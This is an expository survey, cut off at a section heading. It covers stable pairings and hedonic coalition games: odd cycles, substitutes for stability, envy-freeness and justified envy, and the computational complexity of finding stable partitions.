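If every two people give each other the same rank, then everyone's first choice also ranks them first, so everyone can be paired with their favourite. Such rankings can't exist for an odd number of people, because the first choices would divide everyone into pairs.

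Ranks are opposite when the ranks that any two people give each other add up to n, the number of people. With six people, my first choice ranks me fifth, my second choice ranks me fourth, and my third choice ranks me third. Everyone can therefore pair up with their third choice. This pairing is stable because two people who preferred each other to their partners would each rank the other first or second, and those ranks would add up to at most 4 instead of 6.

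With five people there is no such middle choice. Each person's second choice ranks them third, so following second choices from person to person gives cycles in which everyone ranks the next person second and the previous person third. These cycles meet Tan's two conditions. None of them is a pair, and together they cover five people, so at least one must have an odd number of people. With three people, opposite ranks produce the three-person cycle of rankings.

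The guarantee for distances no longer holds when the rankings contain random errors. With such errors, Glitzner and Manlove found no stable pairing in any of their 7,000 problems with 500 people. The guarantee is also lost when people weight traits differently. Suppose people compare each other by age and musical taste. If they all give the two traits the same weights, any two people are equally far apart from both points of view. If one of them cares mainly about age and the other mainly about music, the two distances can differ, and cycles of rankings become possible.

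Dividing people into two camps also makes stability less likely. When everyone prefers anyone in their own camp to anyone in the other, a stable pairing exists only if each camp has one by itself, so the chance is the square of the chance for a single camp. For camps of 2,500, Mertens's formula gives about 31%, whose square is close to the 10% in the table. If the camps have odd numbers, somebody in each must look for a partner in the other camp but would rather have anyone from their own. Ten people in two camps of five therefore have a stable pairing only 35% of the time, compared with 89% for ten people without camps.

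### How few people cause the trouble

A problem can lack a stable pairing because of a small number of people. Glitzner and Manlove counted the people in odd cycles in problems with 500 people and no stable pairing:

| How people rank each other | Average number of people in odd cycles | Average number of odd cycles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.56 | 2.15 |
| Two camps | 22.45 | 2.74 |
| Two traits, personal weights | 13.30 | 4.44 |
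| Distance with errors | 38.30 | 12.58 |

If one person from each odd cycle leaves, the others have a stable pairing. For random rankings, this usually means 2 people out of 500 would have to leave. It can't be just one, because an even number of people can't have just one odd cycle.

The number of people in odd cycles grows much more slowly than the total number of people, n. Mertens's simulations suggest an average of about 2.4 · √(n/ln n) for random rankings, or about 107 people out of 20,000. Pittel proved that the number who would have to leave for the rest to have a stable matching is, with high probability, at most about n^(1/4) times a logarithmic factor.

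### What to do without a stable pairing

Several substitutes for a stable pairing exist, and Gale and Shapley's four-person example shows the drawbacks of each. The first choices of persons 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, all three rank 4 last, and 4 would accept any of them.

The first substitute, half-time partnerships, follows directly from Tan's arrangement. People in a cycle of three or more divide their time equally between the next person and the previous one, and people in a cycle of two are together full-time. Here 1, 2 and 3 each have two half-time partners, while 4 has none. No two people would both gain by giving up time with their less preferred partner to be together. Such a half-time pairing always exists and is quick to find, but it only works if people can split their time between partners. It would suit tennis players who each want two games a week, but not people who need someone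 to share the rent. Players 1, 2 and 3 would also have to play their three games at different times, because only two of them can play at once.

Tan proposed a pairing that is stable among the people in it and as large as possible. To find one, we leave out one person from every odd cycle and pair up the rest. In the example, 4 is an odd cycle of one, so only two people get a partner, such as 1 and 2. Persons 3 and 4 stay single even though they would rather be together. Person 2 also prefers 3 to 1, so the pairing lasts only if 3 remains unavailable.

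In the worst case, this substitute leaves many people without a partner. If 99 people form 33 cycles of three, 33 of them are left out. Random problems usually leave out far fewer. With 5,000 people and random rankings, Glitzner and Manlove found that the largest such pairing was on average only about one pair short of the full 2,500. For distances with random errors, it was about sixty pairs short. These figures assume that the organiser can choose whom to leave out of each cycle. Glitzner and Manlove cite a 2024 result by Kristóf Bérczi, Gergely Csáji and Tamás Király that finding the best pairing becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) if only certain people may be left out.

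David Abraham, Péter Biró and David Manlove suggested pairing everyone while allowing as few blocking pairs as possible. In the example, each of the three ways to form two pairs has exactly one blocking pair. In {1,2}, {3,4}, only 2 and 3 would leave their partners for each other. Abraham and colleagues proved that finding a pairing with the fewest blocking pairs is NP-hard.

Pittel showed that when n people rank each other at random, some complete pairing very probably has at most about n^(3/4) blocking pairs, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. About n^(1/4) people are left over from odd cycles, and each has about n^(1/2) possible blocking partners, which gives a product of about n^(3/4). For 10,000 people, n^(3/4) is 1,000, out of roughly 50 million possible pairs.

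### When people accept only some of the others

Almost all of these results assume that everyone accepts everyone. Chin and Michelen's theorem does, and so do Glitzner and Manlove's simulations. In most real groups, people know only some of the others or are willing to share a room with only some of them. Mertens simulated several patterns of mutual acceptance, with random rankings of the acceptable partners:

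| Who accepts whom | Chance of a stable pairing as n grows |
|---|---|
| Everyone accepts everyone | falls like n^(−1/4) |
| Each pair accept each other with the same fixed probability | falls in the same way |
| Each person has about c acceptable partners, scattered at random | levels off near 1.03 · e^(−0.042c) |
| People accept those near them on a line or grid | falls exponentially |

These conjectures, based on simulations, suggest that rejecting a fixed share of the others makes little difference in the long run. But if people reject nearly everyone, it matters a great deal whether the few they accept also accept each other.

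Suppose everyone has about four acceptable partners. If these are scattered at random, a stable pairing exists about 87% of the time, even in very large problems. If people instead stand in a large circle and accept the two nearest people on each side, the chance falls by about 3% with each additional person, so adding 100 people reduces it to about a twentieth of its earlier value.

The difference comes from short odd circles of acceptance. In the second case, any three consecutive people all accept each other. If each of them ranks the next one first and the previous one second, they form an exclusive circle, which rules out a stable pairing. The chance of this ranking is 1/12 for each person, and the circle can run in either direction, so the chance for the trio is 2/12³ = 1/864. There are as many such trios as people. When the acceptable partners are scattered at random, there are only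 about eleven trios of mutually acceptable people on average, however large the problem is.

The problem can also disappear when people have fewer acceptable partners. If people in the circle accept only their two immediate neighbours, the only possible odd cycle contains everyone. Such a cycle is already rare with five people and becomes rarer as the circle grows. Real acquaintances probably resemble the wider neighbourhoods more than the scattered partners, since people who know the same person often know each other.

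### Pairing in the laboratory

Even if a stable pairing exists, people have to find it and stay in it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental results on the roommate problem* (Molis and Veszteg, 2010), participants made and accepted offers without an organiser. Most decisions fitted the theory, as people made or accepted offers to improve on what they had. But participants kept making mistakes even after gaining experience, and these mistakes often broke up pairings that should have been stable, especially when participants had incomplete information.

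The four people a, b, c and d from the previous section show how one mistake can spread. In the stable pairing {a,d}, {b,c}, person a is with their favourite, but c would rather be with a. If a accepts an offer from c by mistake, b and d are both left alone and may form a pair. Then a and b prefer each other to their new partners and may leave to be together, although both had their first choice at the start. Diamantoudi and colleagues proved that random blocking pairs eventually lead back to a stable pairing if one exists, but their result assumes that people never form a pair that makes them worse off.

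### Random games with larger groups

*Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) studies additively separable games with groups of any size, in which each person assigns an independent random number to every other person. Results for large games depend mainly on the average of these numbers.

If the numbers are spread evenly over a range with a positive average, putting everyone in one group is almost certainly Nash stable. For example, with 1,001 people and an average of 0.1, the group is worth about 100 to each person, and chance variation is too small to make anyone prefer being alone.

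The harder case is when people are as likely to dislike each other as to like each other, with numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. About half of the people would then rather be alone than in the group of everyone. As mentioned earlier, large games of this kind almost never have a Nash stable partition. But they almost always have one that is both individually stable and contractually Nash stable, which Bullinger and Kraiczy find as follows:

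1. Divide the people into twenty sections. Within each section, form small groups whose members all value each other at 1/2 or more.
2. Merge small groups, one from each section, into larger ones that nobody would rather leave to be alone.
3. Add the people who are left over to these larger groups.

The small groups make people happy enough to stay, but they are too small to keep others out. The probability that nobody in a group of four objects to a given outsider is 1/16, so in a large game many people could move. With twenty members, the probability is less than one in a million. If 1,000 people are in fifty random groups of twenty, there are 49,000 possible moves to another group, and the chance that even one of them meets no objection is about 5%. For the same reason, almost everyone has somebody in their own group who would object to their leaving.

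The groups are stable mostly because every group is likely to contain someone who dislikes any given newcomer and vetoes them. These vetoes don't stop several people from leaving together as a blocking group, so how often the core of such a random game is empty is a separate question.

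## Envy-freeness and its conflict with stability

Someone who can't join a group because its members object may still want to replace one of them. Person A envies person B if A would rather replace B in B's group than stay in their own. A partition is envy-free if nobody envies anybody in another group. The idea comes from the division of goods, where envy means preferring someone else's share to one's own.

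### Taking a place and joining a group

Some papers also use "envy" for the wish to join a group without replacing anyone, which Nash stability rules out. A person can want to join a group without wanting to take a member's place, or the reverse. Suppose 1 likes 2 and both are alone. Person 1 wants to join 2 but doesn't envy 2, because taking 2's place would mean being alone. Now suppose 1 is alone and 2 is with 3, whom 1 rejects so strongly that 1 would rather stay alone than be with both. Person 1 doesn't want to join them but envies 3, because taking 3's place would mean being with only 2.

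Wanting to join a group and wanting to replace one of its members are more alike when nobody has enemies. *Partitioning Friends Fairly* (Li, Micha and colleagues, 2023) studies people who have only friends and neutrals and who value a group by the number of friends in it. If someone wants to join a group that contains a neutral, replacing the neutral is just as good as joining. The two wishes therefore differ only when the group consists entirely of the person's friends.

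If groups can have any size, every game has an envy-free partition. When everyone is alone, taking another person's place changes nothing, and when everyone is in one group, there is no other group to envy. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, therefore asked for partitions that are both envy-free and stable.

In some games these two trivial partitions are the only envy-free ones. The one-way circle of three is an example, under both enemy-oriented and friend-oriented preferences. In {1,2}, {3}, person 2 is with an enemy and envies person 3, who is alone. The other partitions with a pair fail in the same way. But the cycle of rejections doesn't create a conflict between envy-freeness and the core, because under each rule one of the trivial partitions is strictly core stable.

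In the three-person cycle of rankings, the trivial partitions are again the only envy-free ones. For example, in the partition {1,2}, {3}, person 3 envies person 1 because 3 would rather be with 2 than alone. But as we saw, neither trivial partition is stable here.

### Justified envy

One person can envy another regardless of what the rest of the envied person's group wants, so in 2018 Suguru Ueda introduced a narrower notion, justified envy, to hedonic games. Envy is justified if everyone else in the envied person's group would also prefer the two to trade places. The term comes from research on school choice, where a student has justified envy if a school they would prefer has given a place to someone with lower priority. *Stable and Envy-free Partitions in Hedonic Games* (Barrot and Yokoo, 2019) added an intermediate notion, weakly justified envy, which requires only that none of the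 others would mind the trade.

Nobody asks the envied person. If that person is alone, there is nobody else to ask either, so the envy is always justified.

Barrot and Yokoo illustrate the three notions with four people. Persons 1, 2 and 3 all value each other at 2 and form a group, and person 4 is alone. Persons 1 and 4 value each other at −7. Person 4 and each of persons 2 and 3 value each other at x, which is positive. Person 4 envies 1, because being with 2 and 3 would be worth 2x. Persons 2 and 3 compare 1, whom they value at 2, with 4, whom they value at x:

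| x | Person 4's envy | The partition {1,2,3}, {4} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not even weakly justified | strictly core stable |
| 2 | weakly justified | core stable, but not strictly |
| 3 | justified | Nash stable, but not core stable |

The last column follows a general rule. If someone has justified envy, that person and the envied person's groupmates would all be better off together, so they form a blocking group. A core stable partition therefore contains no justified envy, as Ueda showed. By the same argument, weakly justified envy creates a weakly blocking group, so a strictly core stable partition contains no weakly justified envy.

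The table shows that even strict core stability allows some envy, and that Nash stability allows justified envy. When x is 3, person 4 wants to replace person 1 in the group but doesn't want to join while person 1 is in it, because the group would then be worth 3 + 3 − 7 = −1 to person 4.

The rule doesn't work in reverse, because an envy-free partition can be unstable. When everyone is alone, nobody envies anyone, but two people who like each other would block the partition.

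### Two rivals for one partner

The two rivals who ruled out strict core stability also show how envy-freeness can conflict with individual stability. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig use this example with numbers. Person 2 and each of the rivals, 1 and 3, value each other at 3, and the rivals value each other at −7. Every partition fails one of the two tests:

| Partition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | envy-free, but 1 wants to join 2, who welcomes it |
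| {1,2,3} | envy-free, but 1 and 3 get 3 − 7 = −4 and would rather be alone |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1 and 3 would rather be alone |
| {1,2}, {3} | individually stable, but 3 envies 1 |
| {2,3}, {1} | individually stable, but 1 envies 3 |

So no partition is both individually stable and envy-free. The two partitions where 2 is with one of the rivals are also Nash stable and core stable, so either kind of stability leaves one rival envious.

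This envy is only weakly justified, because 2 likes 1 and 3 equally. If 2 liked 1 slightly more, the partition {1,2}, {3} would be strictly core stable, as we saw, but 3 would still envy 1.

If the three people are friend-oriented, there is no conflict, because the group of all three is strictly core stable and also envy-free.

### Six people with mutual values

In the example with two rivals, some partitions are individually stable and free of justified envy. Barrot and Yokoo found a six-person game in which none is, although any two people give each other the same number:

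| Two people | Value to each other |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 5, 4 and 6 | 3 |
| 3 and 4, 5 and 6 | 1 |
| any other two | −9 |

An individually stable partition must be individually rational, so two people who value each other at −9 cannot be in the same group. Nothing can offset a −9 for person 1 or person 6, because the people they like have a total value of only 7 to person 1 and 4 to person 6. The only such pair that includes neither of them is 2 and 5. Person 5 would accept 2 only if 3, 4 and 6 were also in the group, and 6 would not stay in that group.

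People can therefore only be alone, in a pair who like each other, or in one of three larger groups. The group {2,3,4} is worth 10 to person 2, 7 to person 3 and 5 to person 4. The group {3,4,5} is worth 6 to person 3, 4 to person 4 and 8 to person 5. The group {4,5,6} is worth 6 to person 4 and 4 to each of persons 5 and 6.

Suppose 1 and 2 are together. There are four possibilities for person 3:

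- If 3 is alone, 5 wants to join, because 3 is worth 5 and any group without 3 is worth at most 4 to person 5.
- If 3 is with 4, person 5 wants to join them and get 8.
- If 3 is with 5, person 4 wants to join them and get 4. Without them, 4 can get at most 3.
- If 3 is with 4 and 5, person 2 envies 5. In 5's place, 2 would get 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 7. The envy is justified, because both 3 and 4 value 2 more than 5.

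In the first three cases the receiving group welcomes the move, so the partition isn't individually stable.

Now suppose 1 and 2 are apart. Person 1 is then alone, because 1 accepts nobody else. Person 2 would join 1 and get 7 unless 2 already has more, which is only possible in {2,3,4}. That leaves only 5 and 6. If they are apart, one of them would join the other. If they are together, 4 would rather join them and get 6 instead of 5, and they would welcome 4. So every partition fails.

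If people keep acting on these wishes, they can go round in a circle:

| Change | Result | Total value of everyone's group |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6} | 32 |
| 2 takes 5's place | {1}, {2,3,4}, {5}, {6} | 22 |
| 5 joins 6 | {1}, {2,3,4}, {5,6} | 24 |
| 4 joins 5 and 6 | {1}, {2,3}, {4,5,6} | 26 |
| 2 joins 1 | {1,2}, {3}, {4,5,6} | 28 |
| 5 joins 3 | {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,6} | 30 |
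| 4 joins 3 and 5 | {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6} | 32 |

With mutual values, a person who gains by joining another group always raises the total, and the starting partition is Nash stable. But taking someone's place can lower the total. When person 2 replaces person 5, persons 2, 3 and 4 gain a total of 5, while person 1 loses 7 and person 5 loses 8.

The core of this game is also empty. Nobody is indifferent to anybody, so whenever a person can join a group without objection, the enlarged group is a blocking group. A core stable partition would therefore be both individually stable and free of justified envy.

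Barrot and Yokoo report that if there are at most five people and any two assign each other the same value, some partition is always both individually stable and free of justified envy, so six is the smallest number of people for which this can fail. They also give a nine-person game with mutual values in which every Pareto optimal partition contains justified envy. Pareto optimality doesn't rule out justified envy because letting the envious person take the envied person's place may hurt the envied person or the people the newcomer leaves behind.

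### When envy-freeness and stability are compatible

When people have top responsive preferences, meaning they judge a group mainly by their favourite part of it, there is always a partition that is individually stable, envy-free and Pareto optimal, but it may not be core stable. Barrot and Yokoo prove this with four people, but three friend-oriented people are enough. Suppose 1 considers only 2 a friend, while 2 and 3 consider only each other friends. Then 2 and 3 both prefer {2,3} to any other group, so every core stable partition contains it. Person 1 is then alone and envies 3.

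To find an envy-free partition, Barrot and Yokoo change the method that produces a strictly core stable one. The original method follows arrows from each person to the others in their favourite part. In this example, it removes {2,3} and leaves 1 alone. The changed method enlarges each set of two or more people before removing it. It adds anyone whose favourite part includes someone in the set, together with everyone the added person can reach by following arrows, and repeats this until nobody is left to add.

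In this example, this brings person 1 into the group. Persons 2 and 3 would prefer to be without 1, but neither gains by leaving alone, because each would lose a friend. They would have to leave together, which individual stability doesn't cover.

The method doesn't enlarge a set of one person, because that person prefers to be alone. Admirers of someone who is alone don't envy that person, because taking their place would not put the admirers in a group with them.

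Barrot and Yokoo also show that if the favourite parts are mutual, the original method gives an envy-free partition. With friend-oriented preferences and mutual friendships, for example, everyone is with all their friends, and taking someone's place in another group would mean losing those friends. Aziz and Brandl had already shown that this partition is stable in a strong sense. No set of people can rearrange themselves among the groups so that one of them gains and none loses, even if they need nobody else's consent.

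Bottom responsive preferences, under which people judge a group mainly by its worst part, give a weaker guarantee. There is always a partition that is core stable, individually stable and free of justified envy. Barrot and Yokoo use the example of the two rivals to show that the weaker form of justified envy is sometimes unavoidable.

The table shows whether a partition with each combination of properties always exists:

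| Preferences | Also free of justified envy | Also free of weakly justified envy | Also envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individually stable partition** | | | |
| Top responsive | always | always | always |
| Bottom responsive | always | not always | not always |
| Mutual values | not always | not always | not always |
| **Core stable partition** | | | |
| Top responsive | always | always | not always |
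| Bottom responsive | always | not always | not always |
| Mutual values | not always | not always | not always |

### Pairs

If groups must have a fixed size, people can't all be alone or all be together, and envy-freeness is a strong requirement even without stability. McKay, Cseh and Manlove (2022) point out in *Envy-freeness in 3D hedonic games* that if everyone has to be in a pair, an envy-free pairing must give everyone a favourite partner. If 1 would rather be with 3 than with their own partner, 1 envies 3's partner.

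This is much more than stability requires. In the circle of four, where everyone prefers the next person to the previous one, the partitions {{1,2}, {3,4}} and {{2,3}, {4,1}} are both stable. In each, two people are with their second choice and envy the partner of their first choice.

When everyone has a partner, by contrast, a pairing is free of justified envy exactly when it is stable. If 1 envies 3's partner, 1 would rather be with 3. If the envy is justified, 3 would also rather be with 1, so they are a blocking pair. Conversely, when everyone has a partner, every blocking pair involves justified envy. All three complete pairings of Gale and Shapley's four people are unstable, so each involves justified envy.

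### Groups of three

McKay and colleagues worked out what happens when everyone must be in a group of three and people add up the values they give each other. No value is negative in their examples, so all of these failures occur without anyone rejecting anyone:

| Values people can give each other | Envy-free | Free of weakly justified envy | Free of justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, mutual | not always | not always | always |
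| 0 or 1, possibly one-way | not always | not always | always |
| 0, 1 or 2, possibly one-way | not always | not always | not always |
| 0 to 6, mutual | not always | not always | not always |

An example with three couples shows how envy-freeness can fail. Each of the six people values their partner at 1 and everyone else at 0. Two groups of three can keep only two couples together, so the third is split. Each person in the split couple envies the two people grouped with their partner, because taking either one's place would reunite the couple. This envy isn't even weakly justified, because the replaced person's own partner would object.

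The problem disappears if three people without friends join them, since each couple can then share a group with one of the newcomers. McKay and colleagues give an exact condition for mutual friendships in which nobody has more than two friends. The friends form rows and circles. A row or circle divides into groups of three if its length is a multiple of three. If two people are left over, it needs one person without friends to complete the last group, and if one is left over, it needs two. An envy-free division exists exactly when there are enough people without friends to complete all these groups.

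Weakly justified envy is easier to avoid. With at most two friends per person, the only games where it is unavoidable consist of two or more circles of four, in which each person is friends with their two neighbours, and one person without friends. The smallest such game has nine people: 1, 2, 3 and 4 form one circle, 5, 6, 7 and 8 form the other, and 9 has no friends.

- Suppose a group contains two people who are opposite each other in a circle, such as 1 and 3. At least one of 2 and 4 is in another group. That person's only friends are 1 and 3, so they would like to replace the third member of the group. Neither 1 nor 3 would mind, because they gain a friend or swap one friend for another.
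- Otherwise, people from the same circle are together only if they are neighbours. Each of the three groups has room for only one such pair, so the two circles can't both split into two pairs. In one of them, two neighbours are together, say 1 and 2, and 3 and 4 are in separate groups without a friend. Person 3 would like to replace the outsider who is with 1 and 2. Person 2 would gain a friend, and 1 would not mind.

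When the only values are 0 and 1, even if they are one-way, some division always avoids justified envy. The organiser can start with any division and repeatedly let a person with justified envy swap places with the person they envy. Suppose x has justified envy toward y. The other two people in y's group must value x at 1 and y at 0, so y loses no mutual friendships by leaving. Everyone x likes in that group likes x back, so x has more mutual friends after the swap than before. Each swap therefore raises the total number of mutual friendships within groups, and the swaps must end. However, with one-way values of 0 and 1, every division into groups of three may have a blocking group, so a core-stable division may not exist.

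Once people can give each other 2 as well, six people are enough for justified envy to be unavoidable. Five of them stand in a circle. Each values both neighbours and the person two places back at 1, and the person two places ahead at 2. Nobody values the sixth person, who values nobody. Two people from the circle have to share a group with this outsider:

- If they are neighbours, such as 1 and 2, the other group is {3,4,5}. It is worth 1 + 1 = 2 to person 5, who would get 1 + 2 = 3 in the outsider's place.
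- If they are two places apart, such as 1 and 3, the other group is {2,4,5}. It is worth 2 to person 4, who would get 3 in the outsider's place.

In both cases the envy is justified, since anyone from the circle is better company than the outsider. The outsider has the same role as the fourth person in Gale and Shapley's example. The other five form a cycle in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, where everyone prefers the next person to the previous one.

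Mutual values rule out this construction, and McKay and colleagues could not design a counterexample by hand. They found one with twelve people by computer, narrowing the search by assuming that it would include one person whom nobody values. They left open whether a smaller example exists, and whether justified envy is always avoidable with mutual values of 0, 1 and 2.

### Limiting envy in groups of equal size

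When envy is unavoidable, an organiser can try to limit it. Li and colleagues study dividing people with mutual friendships into a fixed number of groups whose sizes differ by at most one. They call a division envy-free up to r if nobody could gain more than r friends by taking another person's place.

*Balanced and Fair Partitioning of Friends* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only three people where r = 0 is impossible. Persons 1 and 3 are both friends with 2 but not with each other, and the three must form two groups. Whoever is alone envies someone in the pair. But nobody can gain more than one friend, so every such division is envy-free up to 1.

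Li and colleagues show that r = 1 can also be impossible. Their example has nine people in three camps of three. Everyone is friends with all six people in the other camps and with nobody in their own. If they form two groups, the smaller has four members, so at least two of them are from the same camp. If exactly two are, each of them has two friends in that group. The other group contains the third member of their camp and four of their friends, so either of the two would have four friends after taking the third member's place. If all three members of a camp are in the smaller group, each has only one friend there and would have four after taking anyone's place in the other group.

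Li and colleagues conjecture that r = 2 is always possible, but they prove only that, for n people and k groups, r never has to be larger than a constant times √((n/k) · log k). They prove this by spreading each person's friends as evenly as possible over the groups, so that no one finds another group much more attractive than their own.

Core stability can require the opposite of spreading friends evenly. Li and colleagues show this with a family of examples. In one, twelve people must form two groups of six. Eight of them are all friends with each other, and the other four have no friends. If each group gets four of the eight, each of the eight has three friends in their group and could gain at most one more by taking another person's place. But any six of the eight would rather form a group together, where each would have five friends. The only core stable divisions put six of the eight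 together and leave the other two with the four people who have no friends. Each of those two has one friend in their group and would have five if they took the place of someone in the other group.

Better guarantees are possible if the network of friendships contains no circles. Deligkas and colleagues show that there is then always a balanced division in which any envy would disappear if one more of the envious person's friends, whichever one, left the envied group. This is true even if people like some friends more than others.

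## Deciding whether a stable partition exists

An organiser who knows everyone's preferences may want to decide whether a stable partition exists, to find one, or to check whether a given partition is stable. These tasks can differ in difficulty. In some games, finding a core stable partition is easy but checking whether a proposed partition is core stable is hard.

### Levels of difficulty

Suppose 30 people are already in groups. To check for Nash stability, we look at each person's possible moves, at most 30 per person and 900 in total. To check for core stability, we may have to look at every set of people who could leave together. There are 2³⁰ − 1 such sets, more than a billion, and each additional person roughly doubles the number.

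Computer scientists classify such problems by how hard they are in the worst case. Four classes are relevant here:

- Problems in P have a method that runs in polynomial time. Checking for Nash or individual stability is an example.
- NP-complete problems, which came up earlier, are probably hard to solve, but a "yes" is quick to confirm once somebody supplies a solution.
- For coNP-complete problems, it is the "no" that is quick to confirm. Checking for core stability is often of this kind. One blocking group proves that a partition isn't core stable, but there may be no short proof that a partition has no blocking group.
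- Problems that are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy combine both difficulties. To decide whether a core stable partition exists, we ask whether there is a partition that no group blocks. Even if we guessed the right partition, we might still have to solve a coNP-complete problem to confirm it.

*Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (2026) summarises what is known about existence in additively separable games. The table adds the difficulty of checking a given partition:

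| Kind of stability | Does a stable partition exist? | Is a given partition stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, individual or contractual Nash | NP-complete | in P |
| Contractual individual | always | in P |
| Core or strict core | complete for the second level | coNP-complete |

Sung and Dimitrov proved in 2010 that deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete, as is deciding whether an individually stable one exists. Woeginger placed the same question for the core on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy in 2013, and Peters did so for the strict core in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015). The core and strict core problems remain this hard even if any two people value each other equally and each person is indifferent to all but ten others.

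Programs for NP-complete problems now solve many large cases, so Peters expects finding a Nash stable partition to be manageable in many applications. Finding a core stable partition is a problem on the second level, and would probably require running such a program exponentially many times.

A stable partition isn't always easy to find, even when one is guaranteed to exist. For example, a Nash stable partition always exists when values are mutual. But Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, cite evidence from Martin Gairing and Rahul Savani that there may be no polynomial-time method for finding one.

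### Pairs and groups of three

The problem is much easier for pairs if nobody's list has ties, because the number of steps in Irving's algorithm for n people grows at most in proportion to n². In 1989 Gusfield and Irving asked whether a faster method was possible. Rosenbaum (2025) showed in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Stable Roommates Solvability* that none can be much faster than Irving's, because any method needs answers to a number of yes-or-no questions about people's preferences that grows at least in proportion to n², even if the questions are chosen at random.

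The proof uses a large problem that may contain a three-person cycle of rankings. Suppose there are 400 people of four types, A, B, C and D, numbered from 1 to 100 within each type. Normally, each A can pair with the C of the same number, and each B with the D of the same number. But any A and any B might rank each other and the C with the A's number in a way that makes the three form a cycle, which would rule out a stable pairing. There are 10,000 such trios, and whether each forms a cycle depends on one detail of the A's list and one of the B's. Making sure that none of them does requires learning a large share of these details.

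Ties make the problem harder. *The Strongly Stable Roommates Problem and Linear Programming* (2025) cites Eytan Ronn's proof that, when lists can have ties, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a pairing in which no two people would both be strictly better off together. Such a pairing exists exactly when some way of breaking the ties gives a problem with a stable pairing. If 30 people each have one tie between two names, there are 2³⁰ ways to break the ties.

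Deciding whether a stable pairing exists is easier under a stricter requirement for stability. If two people can also block a pairing when one of them gains and the other is indifferent, a polynomial-time method can decide the question.

McKay and Manlove (2021), in *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences*, prove that deciding whether a stable division into groups of three exists is NP-complete, even if people only give each other values of 0 or 1. If the values are also mutual, a stable division always exists and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

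### Unstable games as building blocks

Many of these hardness proofs start from a small game without a stable partition. They connect copies of this game to a puzzle known to be NP-complete, so that the copies become stable only if the puzzle has a solution.

Woeginger gives a short example by Coralio Ballester. The puzzle is to divide people into trios, using only trios from a given list. To turn it into a hedonic game, we give each person two companions. Suppose person 1's companions are P and Q. Their preferences are as follows:

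- Person 1 likes the listed trios that include person 1 best, all of them equally. After that, person 1 prefers Q to P, and P to being alone.
- P prefers person 1 to Q, and Q to being alone.
- Q prefers P to person 1, and person 1 to being alone.

They would rather be alone than in any other group. If person 1 isn't in a listed trio, the rankings of person 1, P and Q form the three-person cycle, so the partition isn't core stable. If person 1 is in a listed trio, person 1 can't do any better, and P and Q can stay together. The game therefore has a core stable partition exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

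Suppose there are six people and the list contains {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. The first and last trios solve the puzzle, and together with the six pairs of companions they form a core stable partition. Without {4,5,6}, at least three people are left with only their companions, and no partition is core stable. A quick way to decide whether these games have a core stable partition would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

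If values are mutual, pairs can't form this cycle, so the proof needs a different building block. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig use a six-person game with mutual values and an empty core. One of its partitions has only one blocking group, which would give person 6 a value of 11. They copy this game for each person in the puzzle and add a helper for each listed trio. If the sixth members of three copies form a group with their trio's helper, each gets 10¼ from the helper and ½ from each of the other two. This total of 11¼ is more than the 11 they would get in the blocking groups, so they don't join them. If one of the three were missing, the other two would each get only 10¾ and would rather join the blocking groups.

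### How little is needed for hardness

Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, looked for what such proofs have in common. They found that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard if people can have any ranking of their friends, with ties, and the following conditions hold:

- People rank pairs by how much they like the other person.
- A group with an enemy and no friends is no better than being alone.
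- A group with one friend and at least one enemy, or with two friends and at least two enemies, is worse than a pair with any friend.

The problem is hard even if all friendships are mutual and nobody has more than three friends. Peters and Elkind apply this and similar results to people who judge a group by the sum, average or median of the values they assign to its members, or by its worst member. For sums, their proofs use people with at most three or four friends, depending on the kind of stability, while Sung and Dimitrov's earlier proof needed up to eleven.

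The puzzle is to decide whether statements can be labelled true or false so that conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" all hold at once. Each condition becomes a circle of nine people who accept their neighbours and prefer the next person to the previous one. Because nine is odd, the circle is unstable by itself. Three of its members, one for each way to meet the condition, each have a friend outside the circle whom they like best. If one of them leaves to be with that friend, the other eight can form four pairs of neighbours.

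The friends outside the circles must not be available for both "x is true" and "x is false". Each statement therefore has four such friends, T1 and T2 for "true" and F1 and F2 for "false", and two other people, A and B:

- T1 and F1 both like A best, and A likes them equally.
- T2 and F2 both like B best, and B likes them equally.
- T1 and F2 are each other's second choice, as are T2 and F1.
- All four like their friend in a circle least of those they accept.

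If T1 and F1 both joined people from circles, A and T1 would form a blocking pair. If T1 and F2 both did, they would leave their groups to be together. The other two combinations of a T and an F are also unstable. So in a stable partition, only the T's or only the F's can join people from circles, which amounts to choosing whether the statement is true. All the circles become stable only if these choices meet every condition.

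### Whether people can reach a stable partition

Peters and Elkind designed their circles to fit the rest of the proof. Zech and Bullinger show that when people move one at a time, a hardness proof can use any game with no stable partition. If some additively separable game has no stable partition under a given rule about who must consent to a move, then it is NP-hard to decide whether people in additively separable games can reach a stable partition from a given starting partition. It is also coNP-hard (at least as hard as any coNP-complete problem) to decide whether their moves must end.

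This theorem covers Nash stability, individual stability, contractual Nash stability and all the voting rules from the earlier section except the one that requires the consent of everyone in both groups. It is about whether people can reach a stable partition, not whether one exists.

The proof again uses the puzzle with listed trios. People's moves correspond to choosing trios, and one key person can become free to move only if the chosen trios solve the puzzle. To show that it is hard to decide whether people can reach a stable partition, Zech and Bullinger connect this person to an unstable game, whose members never stop moving unless copies of the key person join them and make their groups stable. To show that it is hard to decide whether the moves must end, they remove one member from a game so that its moves always end. The key person takes that member's place and, once free, can start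 an endless series of moves.

### Friends and enemies

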